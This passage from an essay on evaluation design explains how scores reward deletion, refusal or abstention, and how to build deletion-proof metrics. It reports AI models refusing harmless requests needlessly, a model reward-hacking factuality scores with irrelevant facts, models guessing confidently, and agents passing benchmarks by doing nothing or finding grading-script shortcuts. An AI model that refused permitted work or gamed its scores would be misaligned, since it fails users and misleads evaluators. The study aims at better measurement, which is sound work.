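Many good repairs also remove a dangerous ability that the task never needed. Some CWEval tasks involve reading YAML, a format for data and settings. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the Python programs they inspected were always insecure when they used the YAML library's unsafe loader and always secure when they used the safe one. The safe loader does less: it reads plain data but can't build arbitrary Python objects. Programs that use it can still pass the functional tests because the tasks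 don't require those objects.

Joint measures handle such cases well as long as the tests describe what people need. Peng and colleagues ensured this in CWEval by writing a working, secure solution to every task, so a model never has to give up the required function to be safe. Real features have no such guarantee, and their tests may require behavior that nobody wants any more.

A security engineer can judge how likely an attack is and whether validation would prevent it. But whoever is responsible for the service should decide whether to remove the upload feature, after finding out who uses it and what they would do without it. In an emergency, the engineer may have to switch it off before asking.

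If the team does remove the upload, it should change the specification as well as the code. It should openly withdraw the upload's functional tests, take the button off the page and tell visitors where to send their files instead. With `return None` alone, visitors could still press the button and would have no reason to suspect that the site had discarded their files.

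## Language-model safety and accuracy scores that rise when the model says less

The upload function that saved nothing passed both the security scan and the attack test. A language model that refuses every request can also pass a safety test. Suppose every prompt in the test asks for something harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, and the score is the share of prompts the model doesn't help with. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything scores 100%. Some factual accuracy scores have a similar weakness, because a model that makes fewer claims makes fewer false ones.

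### Refusing everything

Researchers ran into this problem while training early assistants to be harmless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper traces this to the training ratings, in which people had preferred evasive replies when a request was harmful. Each rating was reasonable, but the model was penalized little for evading, so it learned to evade more widely.

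The usual response was to add a second test of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (2023) is the best-known early example. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts. For instance, a programmer who asks how to "kill a process" wants to stop a program. A model that refuses everything gets every safe prompt wrong, and one that reacts to keywords can't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

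*OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically, so that researchers can test far more of them. It counts a refusal as needless if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. Its examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper's question is harder to classify, because the same answer would help a shoplifter who claimed to own a shop.

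A test of needless refusal has the opposite shortcut, because a model that answers every request, including unsafe ones, gets full marks on the safe prompts. *XSTest* therefore recommends also testing models on unsafe prompts. It also warns that its test can reveal specific weaknesses but can't establish general strength, since its prompts are short, simple questions in English. In some cases, a tiny change in wording turned a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

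### Two rates in the system cards

Developers now commonly report both rates in the system card, which describes a new model's tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% on harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and has a separate section on harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives a rate of 99.78% for the later Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

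If the two cards used comparable tests, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell by more than four-fifths between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while needless refusals nearly doubled. Reporting only the first rate would have hidden the rise in refusals. The commentary calls the test of harmful requests saturated, meaning that models score too close to 100% for it to distinguish between them, and treats needless refusal as the more informative test. It still calls a needless-refusal rate of 0.23% acceptable, because the harmless prompts came from sensitive subjects. Most of the refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

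For Opus 4.5, the rates of harmful answers (0.22%) and needless refusals (0.23%) are almost equal, but the two errors may not matter equally. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the model would give 0.22 harmful answers and about 23 needless refusals, or roughly a hundred refusals for each harmful answer. That overstates the refusals, since most harmless requests are unrelated to sensitive subjects. But one harmful answer about chemical weapons could do more damage than a hundred refusals. Adding the rates together would hide the judgement about how much each error matters.

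Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high harmless response rates and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. But in coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found in 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more legitimate ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning Astra gained on one measure without losing on the other. A developer couldn't support that claim just by making a model refuse more. OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgemental caveats, a milder way of being unhelpful that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

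These are the companies' tests of their own products. OpenAI built its main set of harmful prompts around cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between cards, because it keeps changing the prompts and the graders.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

A second test can detect needless refusal, but training has to reduce it. In conventional refusal training, a model learns to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that bases the reward on the answer instead. The reward falls in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content and rises if the answer helps the user, either directly or by steering them towards something safe.

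Suppose someone asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. They could be a worried parent or someone planning harm. A refusal contains nothing unsafe, but it helps nobody, so it should score lower than an answer that names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after breathing the fumes. That answer can leave out the quantities that would produce the most gas.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safe-completion training. The paper's controlled experiments are better evidence of that effect.

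*ALTSTEER* (2026) also moves in this direction. The model still refuses the same requests, but its refusals are steered towards explanations and safer alternatives. The paper cites research suggesting that training centred on refusal can be shallow, because the model learns to sound as if it is refusing without its output being reliably safe.

Scoring the answer discourages blanket refusal, but it doesn't settle how much a model should leave out. A user who gets a partial answer, unlike one who gets a refusal, may not realise that the model has withheld something, and the grader has to judge whether withholding it was necessary. More detail isn't always better, either. Anthropic criticises Opus 5 for giving longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations, such as those with people who will take a risk whatever the model tells them.

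### Toxicity filters

Developers can also make a model's output look safer by using a toxicity filter to discard training text or to block text as the model writes. The filter is a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a passage abusive. Developers often use a similar classifier to score the result.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that when these methods lowered toxicity scores, models also became worse at handling text by or about minority groups. Toxicity classifiers often mistake harmless mentions of such groups, or dialects such as African American English, for abuse. The filter then removes ordinary text along with the insults, so the model trains on less of it. The toxicity score improves anyway, because it doesn't measure what the model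 can still understand or write.

Longpre and colleagues later reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering training text for toxicity reduced the risk of toxic output but also worsened performance on standard benchmarks.

### Counting the true claims in an answer

Long answers to factual questions are hard to mark as simply right or wrong, since one biography may contain 40 correct statements and five false ones. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into small claims, checks each one against a reference source and calculates:

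Precision = supported claims / all claims

As *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a model that states a single safe fact scores 1.0 on this measure. A model that states 50 facts without an error also scores 1.0, although that is much harder.

Precision is the average of claim scores, each either 1 or 0, so deletion affects it the same way it affects a course score. If an answer has 18 supported claims and two false ones, deleting one false claim raises precision from 0.90 to 0.947. Correcting that claim instead raises precision to 0.950, but a model that doesn't know the right fact can only delete it.

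Deleting a false claim usually helps the reader, unlike deleting a chart that needs a description. Deletion does harm when the model can't separate its false claims from its true ones. To protect its precision, it then has to drop every low-confidence claim, including many true ones that the reader wanted.

### A model trained to be precise

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, studied what happens when training rewards this kind of score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on six sets of questions. They counted claims with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that uses web searches to check each claim. To measure whether the answers were still useful, they recorded how often GPT-4o chose the new answer over the original model's.

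They first tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The original model wrote ten answers to each training question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest precision. In a later stage they trained the model with a reward, much as Yoon and colleagues did for web pages. The full reward was:

Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. R is 1 if a language-model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weight on detail is λ, and the weight on R is μ.

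| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

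As expected, fine-tuning raised precision by almost 11 points and cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Chen and colleagues also say that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Their published comparison doesn't show this, because the model with the precision-only reward made more supported claims than the original.

The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 1/2, and one with three scores 3/4. An answer with eighteen correct claims and two false ones scores 18/21, or 0.86, so it gets the highest reward despite its errors. Under ordinary precision, the three-claim answer would score higher than the twenty-claim one, at 1 compared with 0.9.

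The precision-only reward led to answers that GPT-4o judged worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail as well made the problem worse. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They also imagine a model that answers every question with the same accurate encyclopaedia article, which would score very well for both precision and detail.

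Adding the judge's preference to the reward fixed most of this. The main version of the model, which had no separate reward for detail, gained 23.1 points of precision over the original and made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o preferred its answers more than half the time. When the researchers gave detail a much larger weight, that share fell below 50% again.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human readers assessed the answers. They did use a different judge for the final test than for training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned what one judge scores highly.

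### F1@K and a worked example

Scores can discourage short answers more directly by measuring recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* measures recall in explanations of motor-racing strategy, where timing data supply a complete list of the pit stops, tyre changes and other facts that mattered. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) measures it in tasks where the user supplies every claim the text must contain.

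For most questions, nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore replaced the list with a number, K, which stands for how many supported claims a user wants. Writing S for the supported claims, the measure is:

Recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

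*VERISCORE* (2024), the paper that introduced VeriScore, uses the same formula and gives an answer with no supported claims a score of zero. Because F1@K is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either precision or recall is low. With K = 20:

| Answer | Supported | False | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detailed, false claims deleted | 18 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
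| Detailed, false claims corrected | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Precision alone ranks the three safe claims above the detailed answer. F1@K scores the detailed answer much higher. It still rises when a model deletes false claims, but it rises more when the model gets the facts right.

Real results show the same reversal. In figures *HalluLens* (2025) reports for an older group of models, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. If all its answers had been alike, each would have contained about 39 supported claims, well short of the measure's target of 64.

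### Choosing K and padding an answer

The choice of K can affect the score as much as the quality of the answers does. In the same comparison, the same GPT-4 Turbo answers scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. A user who wants a short summary and one who wants a full briefing would reasonably choose different values, so K needs to be reported with any published score.

*VERISCORE* sets K for each subject area at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it lowers the standard if all the models make fewer claims. If each made half as many, K would fall from 20 to about 10, and an answer with nine supported claims and one false one would score 0.90, the same as the answer with 18 and two did before. The measure can therefore detect that one model makes fewer claims than the others, but not that all of them make fewer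 than they used to.

Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. This is their main objection, and it is sound, because no single K can be right for every question in a subject. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the formula published in *VERISCORE* caps recall at 1.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces K with a checklist of facts for each training question. The checklist contains only verified facts that the model could already state before this training, so the reward encourages the model to include what it knows without penalizing it for omitting what it never knew.

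A model can also reach K by padding. *Core* (2024) notes that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Padding can help more on F1@K than on precision alone, because it also raises recall. If the checker counts every trivial statement, adding 17 to the three safe claims in the example gives 20 out of 20 and a score of 1.00, and adding ten to the detailed answer raises its score from 0.90 to 0.97 without correcting either error.

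*Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. This would remove the Biden sentences, but probably not the facts about immigration law, which didn't answer the question but were informative and all different.

### When abstaining costs more than guessing

Most scores developers compete on have the opposite fault. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models confidently state falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

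The effect appears in results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the figures for two of the company's models. The last column shows a model that never answers.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% | 100% |
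| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% | None given |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 | 0 |

o4-mini has the highest accuracy, meaning the share of all questions answered correctly, although it was wrong three times out of four. GPT-5-thinking-mini is well ahead on the share of given answers that were right, but a model could raise that share by answering only its easiest question. GPT-5-thinking-mini also scores higher than o4-mini when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, but a model that answers nothing scores higher than both.

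Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a stated level of confidence. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and the model should answer if its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

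Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table shows each model's score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | Right minus wrong, rules not stated | Right minus wrong, rules stated |
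|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. Stating the penalty without the check also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.18.

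The check raised accuracy slightly when the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty. But in that case the researchers had the models choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that models could now abstain without losing accuracy.

With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence, and a model that judged its own certainty well would score above zero. But ranking the models by this score alone would put one that never answers at the top, so the share of questions answered has to be reported with it.

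Kalai and colleagues also accept that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A test that states the penalty for wrong answers measures whether a model can adjust its caution on request, not whether its usual level of caution is right. Accuracy doesn't measure that either. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims.

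Tests of abstention can be as one-sided as tests of refusal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions without the information needed to answer them, and counts abstaining as correct every time, so a model that always abstains would score 100%. The paper says that this test measures only whether a model abstains when it should, and also uses a mixed set of 50 items, some of them answerable. On the mixed set, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they abstained on 10% of the answerable items.

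F1@K corrects the bias towards short answers but brings back some of the reward for guessing. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, its score is 2S / (T + K), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. The answer with three safe claims scores 0.26, so adding any claim with more than a 13% chance of being true would raise its expected score. Even the detailed answer, which scores 0.90, would gain from a claim that is probably false, with a 46% chance of being true.

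## Designing scores that deletion does not improve

F1@K discourages short answers by setting a number of claims that an answer should contain. For a course, a website or a program, someone can usually list the specific content people need. A score based on such a list can meet a stricter condition, that removing a needed item never raises the score.

The average score of the items present rises whenever someone removes a file that scores below the average of the others, no matter how much students need that file.

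### Scoring against a fixed inventory

Suppose someone draws up a content inventory of the N items a course needs before anyone scores it. The score is then:

Score = sum of the listed items' scores / N

A missing item scores zero. Because the number of listed items, N, is fixed, deleting an item that scores q lowers the score by q / N, while repairing it so that it scores r raises the score by (r − q) / N. Deleting a listed item can therefore never raise the score, and any repair that improves the item does better than deletion.

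In the ten-file course, where eight files score 100 and two unreadable scans score 20, the two methods give:

| Change | Average of files present | Fixed inventory of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Repair one poor file to 90 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Delete one poor file | 91.1 | 82.0 |
| Delete both poor files | 100.0 | 80.0 |

The plain average and the fixed-inventory score are equal when every file is present. Deleting one scan raises the plain average to 91.1 but lowers the fixed-inventory score to 82.

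The fixed-inventory score is the average score of the files present (quality) multiplied by the share of listed files that are present (coverage). With one scan deleted, the score is 91.1 × 0.9 = 82.

Health researchers use the same product. *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment* gives the formula as:

Effective coverage = (U / N) × Q

N is the number of people who need a treatment, U is the number who get it, and Q is the health gain they receive as a share of the gain ideal care would give. Researchers introduced the measure in the early 2000s to add quality to crude coverage, which counted everyone who used a service, however poor it was. Most compliance scores already measure quality and need a measure of coverage added.

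*Effective Coverage of Maternal and Newborn Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes a case where every pregnant woman attends at least four check-ups but the care meets only 50% of the standard, so effective coverage is 50%. Perfect care for half the women would also give 50%. These two failures need different remedies, so a course report should show quality and coverage separately as well as their product.

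### What a missing item should score

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that every commonly used measure of poverty falls when a poor person dies. They propose keeping people in the calculation for a normal lifetime of, say, 80 years, even if they die sooner.

Suppose a village always has one poor resident and one better-off resident. The poor live for 40 years and the better-off for 80. When either dies, a similar person is born. Half the living are always poor, but the people born in the past 80 years include two poor people and one better-off person, so the adjusted poverty rate is 67%.

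Kanbur and Mukherjee call the choice of whom to include "deeply normative", and ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should count today. Anyone who draws up a course inventory also has to decide how far back to go. A chapter assigned last term probably belongs on it, unlike a reading the teacher dropped ten years ago.

The result also depends on the value given to whatever is missing. In a study of old-age poverty in 11 European economies, Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) found that the effect of adding the dead back varied with the income they were assumed to have. In the ten-file course, giving a deleted scan the average score of the other files would bring the result back to 91.1, as if there were no inventory. Giving it its last score of 20 would leave the result at 84, and giving it zero would lower the result to 82.

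Medical trials use versions of the last two conventions. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* explains the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers should measure outcomes for everyone who entered the trial. Otherwise a treatment could look better because the patients it failed had dropped out. *Efficacy and tolerability of lithium in treating acute mania in youth*, the plan for a review of trials, assumes that patients who left early did not respond to treatment. For measurements on a scale, it uses a patient's last recorded value where the trial supplied one. The reviewers also planned to check how much these assumptions affected their results.

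For a compliance score, giving a deleted file zero is better than carrying its last score forward. Carrying the score forward removes the gain from deleting a bad file, but it would also let the owner delete a good one without lowering the score.

### Narrow lists and blank files

An owner who controls the inventory can leave the faulty items off it. If the teacher lists only the eight good files, the course scores 100 with or without the scans. The 95% rule for school tests has a similar gap because it covers only pupils on the school's list. Someone with no stake in the score should draw up the inventory, starting from the syllabus and last year's course.

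Blank files are a worse problem. If the teacher replaces each scan with an empty page that the checker scores at 100, the fixed-inventory score rises from 84 to 100. With an inventory of file names, this trick therefore raises the score more than perfectly repairing one scan would.

To prevent this, the inventory has to include each item's purpose. An entry might read "chapter 3, including both tables, readable with a screen reader", and any file that doesn't meet this description would score zero. Listing purposes also lets a teacher merge two files into one better file without losing points. But a person has to read each file to check whether it meets its description, so the inventory takes a lot of work to maintain in a course with hundreds of files.

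### Padding and weights

Owners can also raise a plain average by adding material. Suppose the teacher leaves both scans alone and adds ten short pages, each with a heading, a sentence and a score of 100. The average rises from 840 / 10 = 84 to 1,840 / 20 = 92, although students gain nothing. Adding seventy such pages would raise it to 98, the same as repairing both scans to 90. If the score is calculated from a fixed inventory of pages, the new pages don't count and the score stays at 84.

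Padding can still get onto the inventory if, for example, someone splits one good handout into ten listed files. Weights fixed in advance prevent this, because the ten parts share the weight of the original handout:

Score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of all listed weights

Deleting a file still doesn't raise the score, because the denominator stays the same. Weighting also makes an assigned chapter count for more than an optional handout, whereas Canvas checkers don't make this distinction.

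Each item should be weighted by how many people need it, such as the number of students whose assignment depends on a chapter. Download counts are a worse basis because they understate the need for inaccessible files. Suppose each of the eight good files gets five times as many downloads as each scan. With weights of 5 and 1, the course scores 96.2 before anyone repairs the scans. Essential items that are rarely needed, such as an evacuation plan, also need a minimum weight. Choosing the weights takes time, and an owner can argue for heavier weights on the items that already score well.

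### Taking items off the inventory

Courses change, so an inventory needs a way to retire items. The payment scheme that Britain's National Health Service introduced for family doctors in 2004 shows how this can work and how doctors can abuse it. The scheme paid practices according to the share of eligible patients who received the right treatment, but it let doctors exclude some patients from the calculation, a practice known as exception reporting.

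*Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* lists some of the accepted reasons for leaving a patient out. The patient might already be on the highest dose they could tolerate, or might have refused treatment, in which case the refusal had to be in their medical record. If a practice left out unusually many or unusually few patients, its data needed checking.

In the first year, practices excluded a median of 6% of patients. The study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) found that a 1% increase in exclusions was associated with a 0.31% increase in reported achievement, and that a few practices seemed to have earned high scores by excluding many patients. *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* also found signs of gaming, both in the exclusions and in the number of patients practices recorded as having each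 disease. The practices themselves compiled the disease register, which is in effect the scheme's inventory.

Other evidence suggests that most practices behaved well. A 2008 study, reported that year in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits*, found that doctors rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, reports a median exclusion rate of 2.7% across 8,229 English practices in 2008–9. That is less than half the first-year figure, though the two figures may not cover the same treatments.

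According to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, the excluded patients were slightly more likely than other patients to be older, poorer and ill in several ways, and more likely to die within a year. Some of this is to be expected, because terminal illness was an accepted reason for exclusion. Even so, the score gave managers the least information about some of the sickest patients.

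A university could require a similar record for each retired file, stating why it is no longer needed, what replaces it and who confirmed that no assignment depends on it. Someone whose performance isn't judged by the score should approve the request, and the file should score zero until they do. If one of the two scans is a superseded timetable, retiring it leaves nine files on the inventory and a score of 91.1. Deleting it gave the same score under the plain average, but now someone has checked that students don't need it.

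Publishing a second score that still includes the retired items would show when too many had been retired. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* calculated results this way, dividing by all the patients on each disease register, so practices couldn't improve their results by excluding people. This method would not help if a practice had kept patients off the register.

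### The deletion test

Anyone can test whether a score rewards deletion, even without knowing its formula:

1. Choose an item with a fault in a part that people need, such as a page whose revenue chart has no description, and record its score.
2. Make an empty copy, a copy with the faulty part hidden from the people who need it, and a copy with that part removed.
3. Score all three copies with the same settings and, if there is one, the same inventory.
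4. Reject the score if any copy scores higher than the original.
5. Repeat the test on other items, including some with many faults.

The item needs a fault because a perfect score cannot rise. The procedure is like planting faults to test a checker, except that it tests the scoring formula as well as the rules. Scoring a properly repaired copy is also useful. If hiding the chart earns the same score as describing it, the score gives an owner no reason to do the harder work of writing a description.

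Lighthouse fails the deletion test. In the earlier example of a page with one undescribed image out of ten, deleting that image raised the score from 67 to 86. The security scanner also fails, since it gave a score of 0 to the upload function and a score of 1 to the empty version.

Testing an empty copy has exposed a serious fault in τ-bench, a benchmark of how well AI agents serve an airline's or a shop's customers. It scores agents mainly by checking whether the database is correct afterwards. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse because the ticket is non-refundable. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

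In *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office work, 122 of the 690 tasks require no action, for example because the condition for booking a meeting hasn't been met. An agent that never acts should therefore score about 18%. One real agent scored only 16% overall, with 77% on the tasks that required no action and 2% on the rest. Reporting the two groups separately, as *WorkBench* does, shows whether an agent can complete tasks that require action.

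The deletion test takes very little effort, but passing it proves only that the deletions someone tried did not raise the score. A vendor could choose a nearly perfect example, which leaves little room for deletion to raise the score.

### Combining compliance with content

Three common methods combine a compliance score with a measure of content. A joint requirement sets a minimum for each, a product multiplies them, and a harmonic mean gives an average that stays close to the lower of the two. The table applies all three methods to the ten-file course, with a joint requirement that all ten files are present and their average score is at least 90.

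| Change | Quality | Coverage | Joint requirement | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 100 | Fail | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Repair one poor file to 90 | 91.0 | 100 | Pass | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| Delete one poor file | 91.1 | 90 | Fail | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Delete both poor files | 100.0 | 80 | Fail | 80.0 | 88.9 |

None of them rewards deletion here, but the product and the harmonic mean can do so in other cases.

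The harmonic mean of quality and coverage rewards deletion when most of the material is poor. Suppose one file scores 100 and nine score 5, so quality is 14.5 and coverage is 100. The harmonic mean is 25.3. Deleting six of the poor files raises quality to 28.8 and lowers coverage to 40, and the harmonic mean rises to 33.5. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower number, so an owner whose files have very low average quality can raise the score by giving up coverage. The product of quality and coverage, with coverage expressed as a fraction, falls from 14.5 to 11.5 after the same deletion.

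Multiplying quality by coverage stops deletion from raising the score only if quality is the average of the listed items' own scores. Lighthouse's score isn't such an average, because one undescribed image makes the page fail the whole image audit. On the example page, all ten images are present at first, so coverage is 1 and the product is 67. Deleting the undescribed image raises the Lighthouse score to 86 and lowers coverage to 0.9, so the product rises to about 77.

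Any compliance score has the deletion property when combined with a requirement that every needed item be present, because content with a needed item missing always fails. However, this rule gives no credit for partial progress. Under the version in the table, a course can also pass when one scan still scores 20, because the other files' scores offset it.

Requiring a minimum score for each part prevents deletion from improving the result. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, passes a task only if the overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 on the judge's scale. It does not automatically fail a task for a detected fault, because a fault such as a cited page that can't be retrieved may matter little to the whole. That is reasonable, but it relies on a language model to judge which faults matter, and the model could treat a missing part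 as minor.

The fixed-inventory score is a good way to track a course's progress, but each essential file should also meet a minimum score before anyone declares the course compliant.

### Checks outside the score

Any scoring formula will miss some lost content, because nobody put the item on the checklist or because a useless version of it passes. Other checks can catch some of these losses or reduce the incentive to game the score.

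| Check | What it adds | Main cost | How an owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier version | Finds missing items that nobody listed | Someone has to judge each difference | Delete material before anyone saves the first copy |
| Tasks done by disabled users | Finds content that is present but unusable | Recruiting and paying people with different disabilities | Repair only what the tasks use |
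| Random audits by people | Finds blank files and needed images marked decorative | Skilled staff time | Prepare the chosen items after getting notice |
| Keeping the score out of rewards | Reduces the motive to game it | Less pressure to make repairs | Managers may still reward high scores informally |

The best evidence for before-and-after comparison comes from web repair, where Oyelayo and colleagues found structural changes this way that a violation count does not measure. Comparing the listed items one by one is safer than measuring overall similarity, which can miss a single deleted chart.

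Asking users to complete tasks tests the goal more directly. If the task is to find September's revenue with a screen reader, a page fails if the chart is missing, hidden or described only as "image". The evidence for this method is indirect. Kumar and Wang used screen readers to find faults that a checker had missed, but Jain's one listener didn't notice a fault that the validators had flagged. A small group of users therefore won't notice everything. Changing the tasks and keeping them secret, like hidden tests for coding agents, makes it harder to design a page only to pass them.

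Human review can also find shortcuts before a score comes into use. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks for AI agents, first ran several leading agents on each new task and then reviewed the records of what they did, with help from language models. If an agent had found a shortcut, such as a grading script it could read, the benchmark's developers redesigned the task. Audits can also show that a high score is deserved, as Huang and colleagues' inspection of repaired web projects largely did.

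Random audits are good at showing that a problem exists, but not at finding every case. Suppose 5% of a university's 2,000 courses have lost something students need. A random audit of 60 courses has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but each course has only a 3% chance of being audited. Within a course, auditors have to sample from the inventory, because a sample of the remaining files cannot include deleted ones.

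### Rewarding only what is measured

The case for keeping a score out of rewards comes mainly from economic theory. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

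Their clearest result concerns a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. If the contractor takes no care, the job is worth nothing. A bonus for finishing on time makes each hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so the contractor attends only to speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor gains nothing by favouring either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure lateness.

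Less extreme cases call for a smaller bonus. If the measured task can be measured exactly, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

Reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

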